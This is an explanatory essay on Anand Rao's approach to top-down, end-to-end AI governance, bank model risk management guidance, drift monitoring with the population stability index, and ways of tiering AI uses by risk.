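# Anand Rao on AI governance and model risk management inside companies

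## What does Anand Rao mean by "top-down and end-to-end" AI governance?

AI governance is the set of roles, rules and decision rights by which a company directs and checks its use of artificial intelligence. Anand Rao, who led the global AI practice of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, argues that it should run "top-down", from the board and senior executives to the teams that build systems, and "end-to-end", from the first plan for a system until the company switches it off. The phrases come from a 2021 article in Towards Data Science by Rao and his PwC colleague Ilana Golbin, "Top-down and end-to-end governance for the responsible use of AI".

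Rao came to AI governance from research. According to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, *Anand Rao*, he took a doctorate in AI at the University of Sydney and was chief research scientist at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, where he built simulations made up of many interacting software agents. In 2007, after he had moved into consulting, a research organization in that field gave him its award for the most influential paper of the decade. The paper was on the belief-desire-intention architecture, a design that represents an agent's information, goals and current plans separately. He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, but most of his writing on governance dates from his years at PwC, which was selling governance advice at the time.

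AI governance aims at responsible AI, which means designing, building and using AI so that it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable. In an interview with Siwicki, *How to apply responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rao defined responsible AI in three levels. At the lowest level, AI does no harm and resists attack. At the second, where he places governance, it is also accountable and explainable. Fairness is added only at the top level, which seems inconsistent with his 2021 advice to companies that fairness be one of the criteria for releasing any model.

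A model is a method that turns input data into estimates, predictions or decisions. In machine learning, developers fit the model to data instead of writing out its rules. A use case is an application of AI to one task, such as screening loan applications. The same model can have several use cases, and the possible harm differs between them. For example, a lender might use an estimate of someone's default risk to decide whether to give them a mortgage, or only to decide whether to send them a brochure.

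### Why a model needs more supervision than ordinary software

Rao begins his case for governing AI separately by comparing it with conventional programs. *Data Scientists are from Mars and Software Developers are from Venus*, which he wrote with Joseph Voyles, compares a sorting program with a model that recognizes cat breeds. The sorting program always returns a correctly ordered list, while the cat model might give 45% to tabby and 23% to Egyptian cat for a single photograph. Businesses find such uncertain answers hard to work with.

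The difference between conventional software and models that matters most for governance appears after release. Rao holds that software written to a specification, once it passes its tests, keeps performing until the specification changes. A model depends on past data, so it can get worse even if nobody changes it. His example is a chatbot that answers questions about smartphones and passes the ones it can't answer to a human agent. It works well for a few months. Then manufacturers release new phones that its training data didn't cover, and it passes on more and more calls until it is useless.

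In Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast with Anand Rao*, an interview with a company that sells model-monitoring software, Rao concludes that models need much more monitoring than software does. He says this is because the training data may never have resembled the data a model receives in use, and because users' behavior or preferences, or the wider world, may change. Practitioners call changes after release drift when they can make a model less accurate.

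He overstates the contrast somewhat. Tests seldom cover every possible input, so software that has passed them can still fail, and an unchanged program can break when another system it relies on changes. Rao acknowledges that specifications change too, only less often. But the narrower point his argument needs is still true. A model can keep returning plausible answers while their quality falls, and a company that tests only before launch may not notice.

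The way teams build models is another reason for repeated checks. Software engineers can plan their work as a series of features, but data scientists, as Rao describes them, try out a portfolio of models without knowing in advance which ones, perhaps only a few, will perform well enough. An executive who approves such a project at the start is approving an experiment, so they have good reason to review it again when the results come in.

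### From the board down

Rao and Golbin's 2021 article has a short section on the three lines of defense, which divide risk duties among builders, overseers and internal auditors. PwC's unsigned material gives a fuller account of how decisions pass from the top of a company to its project teams. That material is the firm's work, not Rao's, although PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from 2019, lists him as the first person to contact.

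There, PwC divides governance into six parts. The first, strategy, covers corporate strategy, industry standards, regulation and internal policy. Planning covers the whole portfolio of AI projects and the oversight of programs. The third part, which PwC calls the ecosystem, covers the technology roadmap, suppliers and change management. The last three, which are development, deployment, and operation with monitoring, deal with individual models. People at the top should be able to say who is accountable for a system's results, how the system fits the business strategy, and which controls would reveal a problem. PwC Switzerland's *Governance is the foundation of responsible AI* recommends the same six parts for any industry and any size of AI project, though each company still has to decide what goes in them.

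In PwC Australia's description, most of those decisions belong to an oversight body of executives, compliance staff, technologists, data scientists and managers who own the affected processes. The body decides how much risk the business will accept, and where, in the context of the company's AI strategy. It then writes a playbook for teams with a new idea for AI. PwC Australia argues that without a playbook, each team assesses risk from scratch, which wastes effort and makes it more likely that somebody overlooks a bias. The oversight body does the governing, so the board has a smaller part than "top-down" might suggest, though it needs to hear about AI risks to make sound strategic decisions.

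Suppose a bank's directors decide that every refused applicant must get a reason. The oversight body then requires credit models to produce explanations a customer can read. A project team chooses a simpler model over its most accurate one because it cannot explain the accurate model's results. PwC Australia recommends choosing a simpler system when a complex one would be too hard to explain to a regulator and the simpler one still meets the business need. The best argument for starting at the top is probably that data scientists don't have to decide by themselves what the bank owes its customers.

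Others who advise directors give them more to do. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for boards, calls for a framework that defines the decision rights of the board and management, including how they set ethical standards and who enforces them. EqualAI (2026), a US nonprofit, asks directors in its board playbook to ensure that the company has adequate processes to identify, escalate and mitigate AI risks. Escalation is easy to neglect in a scheme described as "top-down", as Rao's is, but directors cannot revise rules sensibly unless they hear about problems.

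Some of that news comes from outside the company. *Comprehensive AI Governance Needed Now*, an earlier paper that Rao and Golbin wrote with Bonduelle, Enkhtur and colleagues in about 2020, calls for governance that is "holistic, open, proportional and end-to-end". "Holistic" here means that investors, data suppliers, users, regulators and the public all take part. The paper notes that customers of some voice assistants could opt out of data collection only because the public had complained. "Top-down" is not among the paper's four terms, and a chain of command inside one company would not by itself have produced that opt-out.

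### One home-loan model, from catalog to retirement

Both the paper and the later title use the term "end-to-end." Bonduelle and colleagues define it as governance from an application's design to its retirement. They complain that most effort goes into the period before launch, even though applications change afterward. Their example is a phone app that showed people their own faces in old age. Its makers meant it as fun for a fairly small audience, but it spread quickly, and people began to ask why it was collecting the pictures.

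The paper allows an exception where an application's purpose, focus and users stay much the same. This seems to conflict with Rao's argument about data, because a home-loan model can keep the same purpose and customers for years and still go wrong when interest rates rise.

Rao laid out the stages in a 2021 practical guide, AIwire's *Building and Implementing Responsible AI*. A home-loan model can illustrate how they follow one another.

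The lender first enters the model in a catalog of all its AI, recording which systems contain it, how staff will use it, and what physical, emotional or financial harm it could do. For a home loan, the obvious harm is a wrongful refusal. Rao wants companies to do this before development starts, though those that already run AI have to catalog it retroactively. Next comes scoping, when the lender decides what to build based on the business requirement and the data it holds. In the design stage, the team works out how the model will fit into a larger application, for instance whether it declines applicants outright or sends doubtful cases to a loan officer.

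The team then explores the data and keeps a datasheet, a record of why and how someone collected a data set and which uses suit it. The lender's datasheet might show that the records cover only people whose loans it once approved, in which case the model would learn nothing about how the others would have repaid. Bonduelle and colleagues give an invented example of a similar problem. An engineer trains a walking exoskeleton indoors with more than 100 young volunteers, and a man of 92 falls and injures himself when he tries it on wet ground. Comparing a written description of the training data with one of the intended user would have exposed the mismatch. Datasheets also help across projects because, as PwC Australia points out, a flaw in one data set spreads to every model that a company builds from it.

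While building the model, the team fills in a model card with the chosen algorithm, the intended use and ethical considerations. Rao also wants people to review the assessments of social impact and risk.

The acceptance criteria come next, and the parties should have agreed on them at the outset. Rao lists ten subjects for them: performance, interpretability, explainability, fairness, safety, control, security, privacy, robustness and reproducibility. He gives no thresholds, which would be hard to set for every industry at once. He also recognizes a tradeoff between accuracy, explainability, fairness and security in every AI system. Suppose the lender requires the model to catch at least 80% of the loans that later default, and allows a difference of at most two percentage points between the approval rates of equally creditworthy men and women. If the model catches 85% but shows a gap of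 four points, it fails, and under Rao's rule the lender should not deploy it in its current state.

Some businesses relax the threshold and go ahead anyway. Rao accepts this in exceptional cases, provided that the decision is made by the business sponsor or product owner, meaning the manager who wants the model for the business or is responsible for the product. "Data scientists should not make this decision," he says. This division makes sense because data scientists can measure a gap of four points, but whether to lend on those terms depends on what the company owes its applicants and how much legal risk it will take. The rule also makes a specific person responsible for the choice.

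Its weakness is that the sponsor is often the person who most wants the launch. In the AIwire guide, Rao does not define an exceptional case or require anyone outside the project to agree to the waiver. Validation, meaning testing by people independent of the builders, would provide part of the missing check.

In project management, a stage gate is a point where named people must give approval before work continues. Fiddler AI recommends Rao's article "Six stage gates to a successful AI governance" to its audience. The decision on a failed criterion works like a stage gate between testing and deployment.

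Once the model is live, the team monitors its performance and retrains, refines or retires it as necessary. The lender also has to explain its decisions to the people it turns down. Rao used this example in the Fiddler AI interview and said that blaming the algorithm is not a good defense. An adequate reply might tell the applicant which five factors the lender examined, by what percentage the application fell short, and how to get a better result next time. The team can give that reply only if someone asked for explainability at the design stage, so this late stage of Rao's process depends on an early one.

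### How many companies work this way?

Much of the survey evidence on this comes from firms that sell help with AI governance and gain when clients believe they are behind, though the numbers may well be right. PwC surveyed about 250 senior executives in May and June 2019. Among businesses that were using or trying out AI, 25% had not considered it as part of their corporate strategy, and only 25% would definitely prioritize the ethical implications of an AI system before investing in it. PwC published these figures in a guide that ends by offering its services. Rao's own 2021 guide puts the share of companies with an ethical AI framework at 20%, without citing a source.

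A larger effort followed in February and March 2024, when researchers from Stanford University and Accenture, itself a consulting firm, surveyed 1,000 organizations around the world for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). They accepted answers only from top executives with insight into responsible AI decisions, excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million, and focused on those that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years. The sample therefore leans toward companies that already take responsible AI seriously, and the executives were assessing their own organizations.

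Each organization received two scores between 0 and 100. The organizational score reflects plans and processes in eight areas, including procurement, risk assessment and monitoring, with answers in each area scored at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. The operational score reflects measures in the AI systems themselves, such as bias mitigation or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A measure scored 100 if it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise. The researchers then sorted the averages into five levels, from "initial" at 12.5 or below to "optimized" at 87.5 or above.

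They reported significant progress toward maturity, along with a gap between planning and execution. The scoring could explain part of any such gap, because a company that was halfway along in everything would get 50 (the middle level) for its organization and 0 (the lowest) for its operations.

This survey is also difficult to use as a test of Rao's claim because Reuel and colleagues drew on PwC publications from 2019 and 2021 when they added governance and leadership to their definition of responsible AI. A company therefore earns points for having the kind of structure PwC recommends, but its maturity score does not measure whether that structure prevents harm.

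In a Gartner survey from about the same time, which FutureCIO reported in a 2024 article on AI governance, 55% of respondents had no AI governance framework yet, though 40% had begun to develop one. Another 46% had a framework, and most of these had extended an existing one (34%) instead of creating one for AI alone (12%). PwC Australia had offered companies the same two options, of which extending an existing framework is the cheaper.

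In January 2026 EqualAI reported that 62% of directors set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. Oversight requires that time, but a board can spend all of it on catching up with competitors and never discuss who may waive a failed fairness test. NACD's *Director Essentials*, guidance from the US directors' association, recommends regular agenda time for AI and suggests regulation, competitive threats and sessions with outside experts as topics. It also describes a board that felt a new urgency after seeing that competitors were already using AI.

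These surveys used different questions and different respondents, so their percentages do not show a trend. They also do not compare failures at companies whose boards lead on AI with failures at other companies. For now, the top-down claim rests on a reasonable argument about who should make which decision.

### Delay and paperwork

A product manager might object that approval from above slows every project and that the documents soon become an end in themselves. Rao's own work supports much of this objection. Bonduelle and colleagues admit that governance has typically run in monthly or annual cycles, while an application can gain many users within days. In the version of their exoskeleton story that ends well, the engineer's precautions lengthen development. Rao told Fiddler AI that most organizations were still experimenting with responsible AI, and he blamed "too many frameworks, too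 many documents" among other things. He also told the magazine CIO, in a remark reproduced on his university profile, that generative AI tools and models change so quickly that companies struggle to put the technology into operation.

To limit delay, he proposes making the process heavier or lighter according to the possible harm. A badly targeted advertisement does a person much less harm than a refused loan, so the advertising team can have more room to experiment. PwC Australia adds that a company that has settled its rules once can make later decisions efficiently. This is plausible for a bank's tenth credit model, but less so for the first system of a new kind, which has no precedent in the playbook. PwC Australia gives no measurements of the time saved.

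The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer. Rao responds to the surplus of frameworks by borrowing from model risk management instead of inventing another. This is the banking practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models, which financial firms had used for around 25 years when he spoke. PwC Australia notes that a datasheet can be as simple as a shared word-processing document. But the length of a form matters less than whether anyone with the power to stop a project reads it. *Ensuring that responsible humans make good AI real*, from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, addresses this more directly by calling for people with the right skills to have the power to make or influence design and deployment decisions at the right time.

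A lender that followed Rao's guide could count from its own files how many models failed a criterion and how many of those went live anyway. If sponsors waived most of the failures, exceptions have become routine and the approval is a formality.

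## Why does he borrow model risk management from banks?

Rao borrows from banks largely because he wants companies to get started on AI governance. In the interview with Fiddler AI, he said that companies are "loath to get onto yet another new bandwagon" and adopt an unproven process. An executive who has already been shown several ethics frameworks may be more open to a routine that banks already use.

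Rao's estimate that banks have practiced model risk management for around 25 years is about right. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, lists guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997. Long use doesn't prove that a practice works, though. Microsoft's *The Three Lines of Defense Against Model Risk*, a white paper by the vendor Fairly AI, recounts how JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on trades in 2012 and faced another $900 million in fines. The paper attributes the loss to a flawed risk model, dysfunctional management and overreaching traders. US regulators had published their most thorough guidance on model risk only a year earlier. Fairly AI still recommends banks' methods to other industries, and one disaster doesn't show how many others those methods prevented.

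### What regulators asked of banks in 2011

That guidance was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It describes the practice Rao was borrowing and was in force while he was advising companies at PwC, though regulators replaced it in April 2026.

It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert judgment as long as the output is a number. A method for scoring home loans therefore counts as a model whether it uses a short formula or machine learning.

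The regulators say model risk has two sources. A model may contain an error, such as a badly chosen sample or a mistake in the code. Or people may misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to a new product or relying on it after customers have changed their behavior. Accuracy tests alone do not catch misuse. A score that a lender built to decide who gets a brochure may be just as accurate when the lender uses it to refuse mortgages.

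A bank has to know which models it has to control either risk. The regulators asked for a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should include the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. It should also list exceptions to policy and estimate how long the model will remain valid. Rao's catalog of AI systems is similar, but it adds the harm a system could do to people and lacks the estimate of validity, which is useful for models that get worse with age.

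Development starts with a clear statement of purpose. Developers should then document why they chose their method and data, and test the model under extreme inputs and unusual market conditions as well as ordinary ones.

The next step is validation. Validators should generally be independent of both the model's builders and its users, with no stake in the verdict. They examine whether the design makes sense and whether the evidence supports it. They also back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with what happened during a period the developers did not use to build it. Validation continues after launch, with a review of every model at least once a year. If staff, such as loan officers, often override a model's decisions and the overrides turn out well, the model probably needs revision.

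The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A competent validator lacks influence if nobody has to act on their reports. A model's users can also challenge it, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

That last warning applies to Rao's rule that a business sponsor may waive a failed test. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies except under very tight constraints. Risk-control staff could restrict a model's use, and any exception they granted to normal validation was temporary, with safeguards such as deadlines. A company that adopts banks' model risk management would benefit from adopting these limits too.

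The board was responsible for the whole arrangement. Directors could delegate the work to senior managers, who had to report regularly on significant risk from individual models and from all models combined. The combined risk matters because several models may rely on the same data or assumption and fail together. This part of the guidance comes closest to what Rao means by "top-down".

### The rules since April 2026

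On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's letter to the regional reserve banks, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance replaces SR 11-7. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old title and most of the old ideas, including effective challenge, validation, monitoring and the model inventory.

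The revised guidance is lighter. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They have also dropped the annual review and the section on boards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk.

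The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance still covers other machine learning, so it would apply to a bank's home-loan model but not to a chatbot that drafts the refusal letters.

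In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. A July note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described that request as planned. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own.

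These changes weaken one of Rao's supporting arguments. He told Fiddler AI that regulation was probably coming soon and would force companies to standardize and act. In US banking, regulators have since moved toward more discretion. A company can still copy the 2011 practices, but it can no longer say that US regulators ask banks to follow all of them.

### What machine learning needs in addition

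The 2011 guidance already called for developers to show that their data were suitable and to track any ways the data failed to represent the bank's customers. This isn't enough for a model that learns from past decisions, because a data set can match a lender's past customers perfectly and still contain the prejudices of the loan officers who chose them. Rao wants teams to ask whether a model is absorbing institutional or historical bias.

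Neither version of the guidance includes a fairness test. In 2011 the regulators described model risk in terms of financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 text narrows this to "adverse financial consequences". Under that definition, wrongly refusing an applicant counts only if the mistake costs the bank money. Other laws protect borrowers, but a hospital or employer that copied only the model risk guidance would be adopting rules designed to protect the institution. Rao's fairness criteria and his assessment of harm to people are therefore a substantial addition.

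Explanations also need extra work. The 2011 guidance called for documents that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates and where its limits are, which helps a validator. Rao adds that different people need different explanations: a clinician who uses a model to read X-rays may want detailed charts of its behavior, while a loan applicant probably wants a few plain sentences. A regulator may need something else. For validators, the 2026 text says that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory.

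Rao also asks for closer monitoring, and here banks have a simple tool to lend.

### A worked example of drift

The population stability index measures how far the mix of cases reaching a model has moved from the mix its developers expected. An analyst divides the cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. As an illustration, suppose a lender groups applicants by how much debt they have relative to income.

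| Debt relative to income | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The total is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate shift worth investigating, and anything higher means a large shift that calls for a review of the model. Some analysts set the upper threshold at 0.20. The lender should find out why more indebted people are applying.

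These thresholds are conventions, and they can mislead when there are few cases. With ten equal groups and only 100 recent applicants, the index would average roughly 0.09 by chance, even if nothing had changed.

A high index also doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of the low-debt group, 8% of the medium group and 16% of the high-debt group will default, and these predictions remain correct. The expected default rate across all applicants rises from 7.6% to 9.4% only because the mix has changed. If instead the mix stays the same and a rise in interest rates doubles defaults in every group, the index is zero, but the model predicts only half the actual defaults.

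Comparing predictions with actual defaults would settle the question, but borrowers can take years to default on home loans. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended using early-warning measures soon after a model's launch, but insisted that these could not replace back-testing over the longer period. The stability index can serve a similar purpose by helping the lender decide what to investigate before the outcomes are known.

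### Companies without a bank's staff

Outside finance, few companies have a department of validators to run such checks or a supervisor who asks to see the results. *Derisking AI by design*, an article from the consulting firm McKinsey (Aristi Baquero, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2020), describes a large North American energy company that found thousands of analytics applications in use without clear oversight. The company appointed a model manager, whose team set out to list the models, rank them by importance and write standards for development and review. McKinsey expects less regulated companies that adopted analytics recently to build these capabilities nearly from scratch. Rao's "well-established" process would be new to these companies, even if they can copy its design.

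McKinsey also argues that review by a validation department alone comes too late. Banks typically assess a model every one to five years, and the review takes six to 12 weeks after development ends. A fraud model may need retraining every week to keep up with new scams, so the team would have retrained it about six times by the end of even a six-week review. If the validators find a serious fault, the team may need another full development cycle. McKinsey therefore wants checks throughout design, data collection and building, with automatic monitoring afterward.

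Much of this criticism concerns how banks worked, since the 2011 guidance already called for them to validate material changes and keep checking models after launch. The criticism is also compatible with Rao's approach, which includes reviews throughout a model's life. Validators could handle weekly retraining by approving the retraining procedure and its limits, then examining a new version only when it falls outside those limits.

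But early checks by developers cannot replace independent ones. In McKinsey's own example, a food manufacturer built a model to forecast demand, and it appeared to beat the company's experts. Before launch, outside reviewers discovered that one of the model's inputs contained the actual demand it was supposed to predict. Without that input, the model did worse than the experts. The review came late enough to force a complete redesign, but it caught an error the builders had missed.

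### Purchased models and agents

Bank methods become harder to apply when a company buys a general-purpose model. The 2011 guidance told banks to obtain a vendor's evidence and test results, validate their own use of the product, and plan for its withdrawal. When a bank could not see the code, it could vary the inputs and compare the results with those of other models. This still works for a purchased credit score. Generative systems are harder, partly because sound development starts from a clear purpose, while a single chatbot may both summarize contracts and answer customers. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose bots.

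A company can narrow the problem by validating each use case instead of the whole model. A lender could test a purchased chatbot on a few hundred real mortgage questions, have loan officers grade the answers, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The lender would learn a good deal about how the chatbot handles mortgage questions, but little about anything else. It also depends on the vendor to announce changes, and Rao has remarked on how quickly generative models change. US regulators are also revising their guidance on suppliers. Comments on the non-binding proposal are open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

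A credit model returns a score, which the bank can later compare with what the borrower did. An agent, by contrast, might request documents, update a file and send a payment, and it may not take the same steps twice. The bank would learn little from an average error rate about the one payment in ten thousand that goes to the wrong account. The journalists Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

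The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, not on its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But April's definition of a model excludes most rule-based software, so a company that used it to build its inventory could omit the riskier system.

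Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adjust how often and how independently they validate systems that change quickly or give varying answers. They may also record what an agent is allowed to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must approve an action or suspend the agent. They may monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The framework offers considerations for examiners, not a tested method, and creates no new requirements for banks.

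The inventory entry for an agent that handles loan files would need to list the agent's permissions and name someone who can revoke them immediately, because an annual validation report would be of little help if the agent started paying the wrong people.

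## How should a company rank its AI uses by risk?

Once a company has listed its models, it has to decide how closely to check each one. Few companies could afford independent validation and senior approval for every low-risk model, such as a spam filter. Rao's scheme therefore depends on risk tiering, or sorting use cases into risk levels so that riskier ones get stricter checks.

Applying the same strict rules to every system would also make some systems worse. PwC's 2019 white paper *Explainable AI* warns that requiring every system to explain every decision could make systems less efficient and push designers toward models that are easy to explain but less capable. People gain little from an explanation of why a filter sent an email to the spam folder.

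### Rao's questions about harm

Rao has proposed five dimensions of AI risk, which Fiddler AI summarizes as time, stakeholders, sectors, use cases and sociotechnical risk. Time separates near-term risks from long-term ones. Stakeholders include the people who benefit from a system and the people it affects. Sector matters because banks and hospitals face risks that the average company doesn't. For use cases, Rao objects to broad labels such as "reputational" and wants teams to work out what could go wrong in each scenario. The sociotechnical dimension covers how people use the system, what its interface looks like and how it relates to its users.

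If a bank asked the stakeholder question about a home-loan model, it would find that it gains from fewer defaults, while the model's mistakes harm applicants who are wrongly refused. By asking the sociotechnical question, the bank would distinguish a score that a loan officer can overrule from one that triggers an automatic refusal.

The dimensions help a team find risks, but they don't rank use cases. (They differ from the five "dimensions" in PwC's toolkit, which are areas of work such as governance and security.) To rank use cases, Rao adds a harm assessment based on how many people will use the model and how they would be affected if something went wrong. He contrasts advertisements with loans, and considers a wrong judgment about someone's health worse than either.

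The first question needs a small correction, because the people a model can hurt are often not its users. At a bank, 50 loan officers might use a model to assess 40,000 applicants. A team that has already worked through the stakeholder dimension would know to count the applicants.

### Two methods from PwC

*Explainable AI* contains a more detailed method called "use case criticality". The paper's last page appears to list Rao as one of five authors, with Chris Oxborough, Euan Cameron, Andy Townsend and Christian Westermann, so he shares the credit for it. The method has six criteria:

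- Revenue: the economic impact of a single prediction, plus the value of understanding that prediction and the overall pattern.
- Rate: how many decisions the system makes, which could be two billion a day or three a month.
- Rigor: how accurate the system is and how well it copes with data it has not seen.
- Regulation: what the law allows and how much testing it demands.
- Reputation: how far the use could affect the company's standing.
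- Risk: the potential harm from a bad outcome, including harm to customers, staff and society.

The result guides how much explanation, testing and ongoing control a new use needs. For a system already in operation, the company compares how well it can explain the model with how well it needs to. If it can explain the model better than it needs to, PwC suggests it can give up some explainability for more accuracy.

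The method's weakness is that it mixes business value with harm. PwC writes that three economic factors predominantly drive criticality in practice, then tells companies to place a higher value on matters such as reputation and executive risk. Its description of the criteria includes no weights to settle this conflict. Only the last criterion explicitly mentions harm to customers, alongside operational and technology risk. A company could follow the method and still give most of its attention to the models that earn the most money.

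PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit uses a shorter rule, in which the rigor a use requires depends on its criticality and vulnerability. The firm introduced the toolkit at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, where Rao was a speaker, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. But the fullest account of the rule, *Five practical steps to make Artificial Intelligence (AI) interpretable*, is credited to four other PwC staff, who define criticality as the extent to which human safety, money and the company's reputation are at risk.

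Vulnerability is the likelihood that the people working with a system will distrust its decisions and override them, which would make the system redundant. In comments on a US government draft about explainable AI, PwC (2020) gave pilots and doctors as examples of users with high vulnerability. In an earlier interview with SiliconANGLE (2018), Rao's colleague Ilana Golbin had applied the idea to customers' willingness to use a technology and accept its decisions.

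PwC's example is software that uses data from 25,000 patients to recommend treatments for multiple sclerosis. Doctors would not adopt it unless they could trust its results and explain them to patients, so it needed a high level of explanation. Doctors' reluctance is a good reason to explain a model but a poor measure of the harm it could do. If a loan officer accepts every score without question, vulnerability in PwC's sense is low, but applicants have lost the safeguard of someone questioning the score. A company that ranks uses by possible harm should therefore also ask whether users trust the model too much.

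### Why multiplication can put the harms in the wrong order

A company could multiply its answers to Rao's two questions. For example, it could estimate how many people each system's errors would affect in a year and rate the harm to each person from 1 (trivial) to 5 (grave).

| Use | People affected by errors | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising recommender | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
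| Loan model | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |
| Diagnostic aid | 40 | 5 | 200 |

The product is far higher for irrelevant advertisements than for 40 wrong diagnoses, the reverse of Rao's order. A wider severity scale would not easily fix this, because the company would have to rate a wrong diagnosis as 50,000 times worse than a bad advertisement for the two uses to score equally.

A severity floor corrects the ranking. Any use with a credible chance of grave harm goes into the strict tier, however few people it affects, and one that could cause serious harm, such as a wrongful refusal, goes at least into the middle tier. The company can then use the number of people affected to move a use to a higher tier or to decide which use in a tier gets attention first, but never to move a use to a lower tier. Someone can invent a story in which almost any system kills a person, so to show that a grave harm is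 credible, the company would need to write down how it could happen and why that is plausible.

With that floor, the three uses fall into three tiers. The checks below are again an illustration, and neither Rao nor PwC prescribes them.

| Tier and use | Testing | Approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: advertising recommender | The team tests accuracy and checks that the system blocks banned products | Product manager | Automatic monthly checks and a review of complaints |
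| Middle: loan model | Independent validators test accuracy, gaps between groups and explanations of refusals | The company's oversight body | Monthly checks for drift, then comparison with actual defaults |
| Strict: diagnostic aid | Independent validators test it on each main patient group, then doctors try it without acting on its results | The oversight body and a senior doctor, within risk limits the board has approved | Weekly review of wrong diagnoses, with a named doctor able to switch it off |

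The middle tier is still demanding, and many lenders would reasonably put their loan model in the strict tier. A company's own ranking also doesn't exempt it from the law. The EU's AI Act sets four risk categories, and its duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. These dates follow a postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

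### Where ratings go wrong

Many companies score likelihood and impact instead of counting people. IndiaAI's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*, from an Indian government website, scores impact in seven categories, takes the highest score, and multiplies it by a likelihood from 1 to 5. A result of 15 or more counts as high risk. Taking the highest impact score is sensible because six minor effects can't hide a major one, but multiplying it by likelihood is harder to defend.

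On such a scale, 4 is worse than 3, but nobody has measured by how much. Suppose impact also runs from 1 to 5. An unlikely disaster (likelihood 2, impact 5) scores 10 and ranks below a likely but moderate problem (likelihood 4, impact 3), which scores 12. If the company relabeled the worst impact level as 10 instead of 5, the disaster would score 20 and rank first, although neither risk had changed. A severity floor avoids this problem because it relies only on the order of the levels.

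Yes-or-no questions also avoid the arithmetic. PwC describes a decision tree that asks about the type of use, its importance, and its complexity and uncertainty. The questions still need care, because PwC's examples of inherently very risky uses include client-facing systems and those that directly affect consumers, and an ordinary advertising recommender could be both.

Whoever fills in the form may also want a particular answer. A strict rating can add months of work, and the team's manager may have promised a launch date. The team can choose a lower rating without lying, because "moderate" can cover a wide range of harm. It is harder to give a misleading answer to a factual question, such as whether the system can refuse an applicant before a person has looked at the case. Someone outside the project should still review the rating.

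Even an accurate rating can go out of date. If a company starts using the advertising recommender to choose who sees job vacancies, a bad result could deprive someone of the chance to apply for work. A rating should therefore state the use it covers and lapse when that use changes.

### Ranking agents by what they can do

Two recent frameworks, both abbreviated ARC, try to rank AI agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The framework starts with what an agent can do without a person, such as run code, make payments or search the internet. The company then looks up the risks of those capabilities, and of the agent's components and design, in a register that links each risk to controls.

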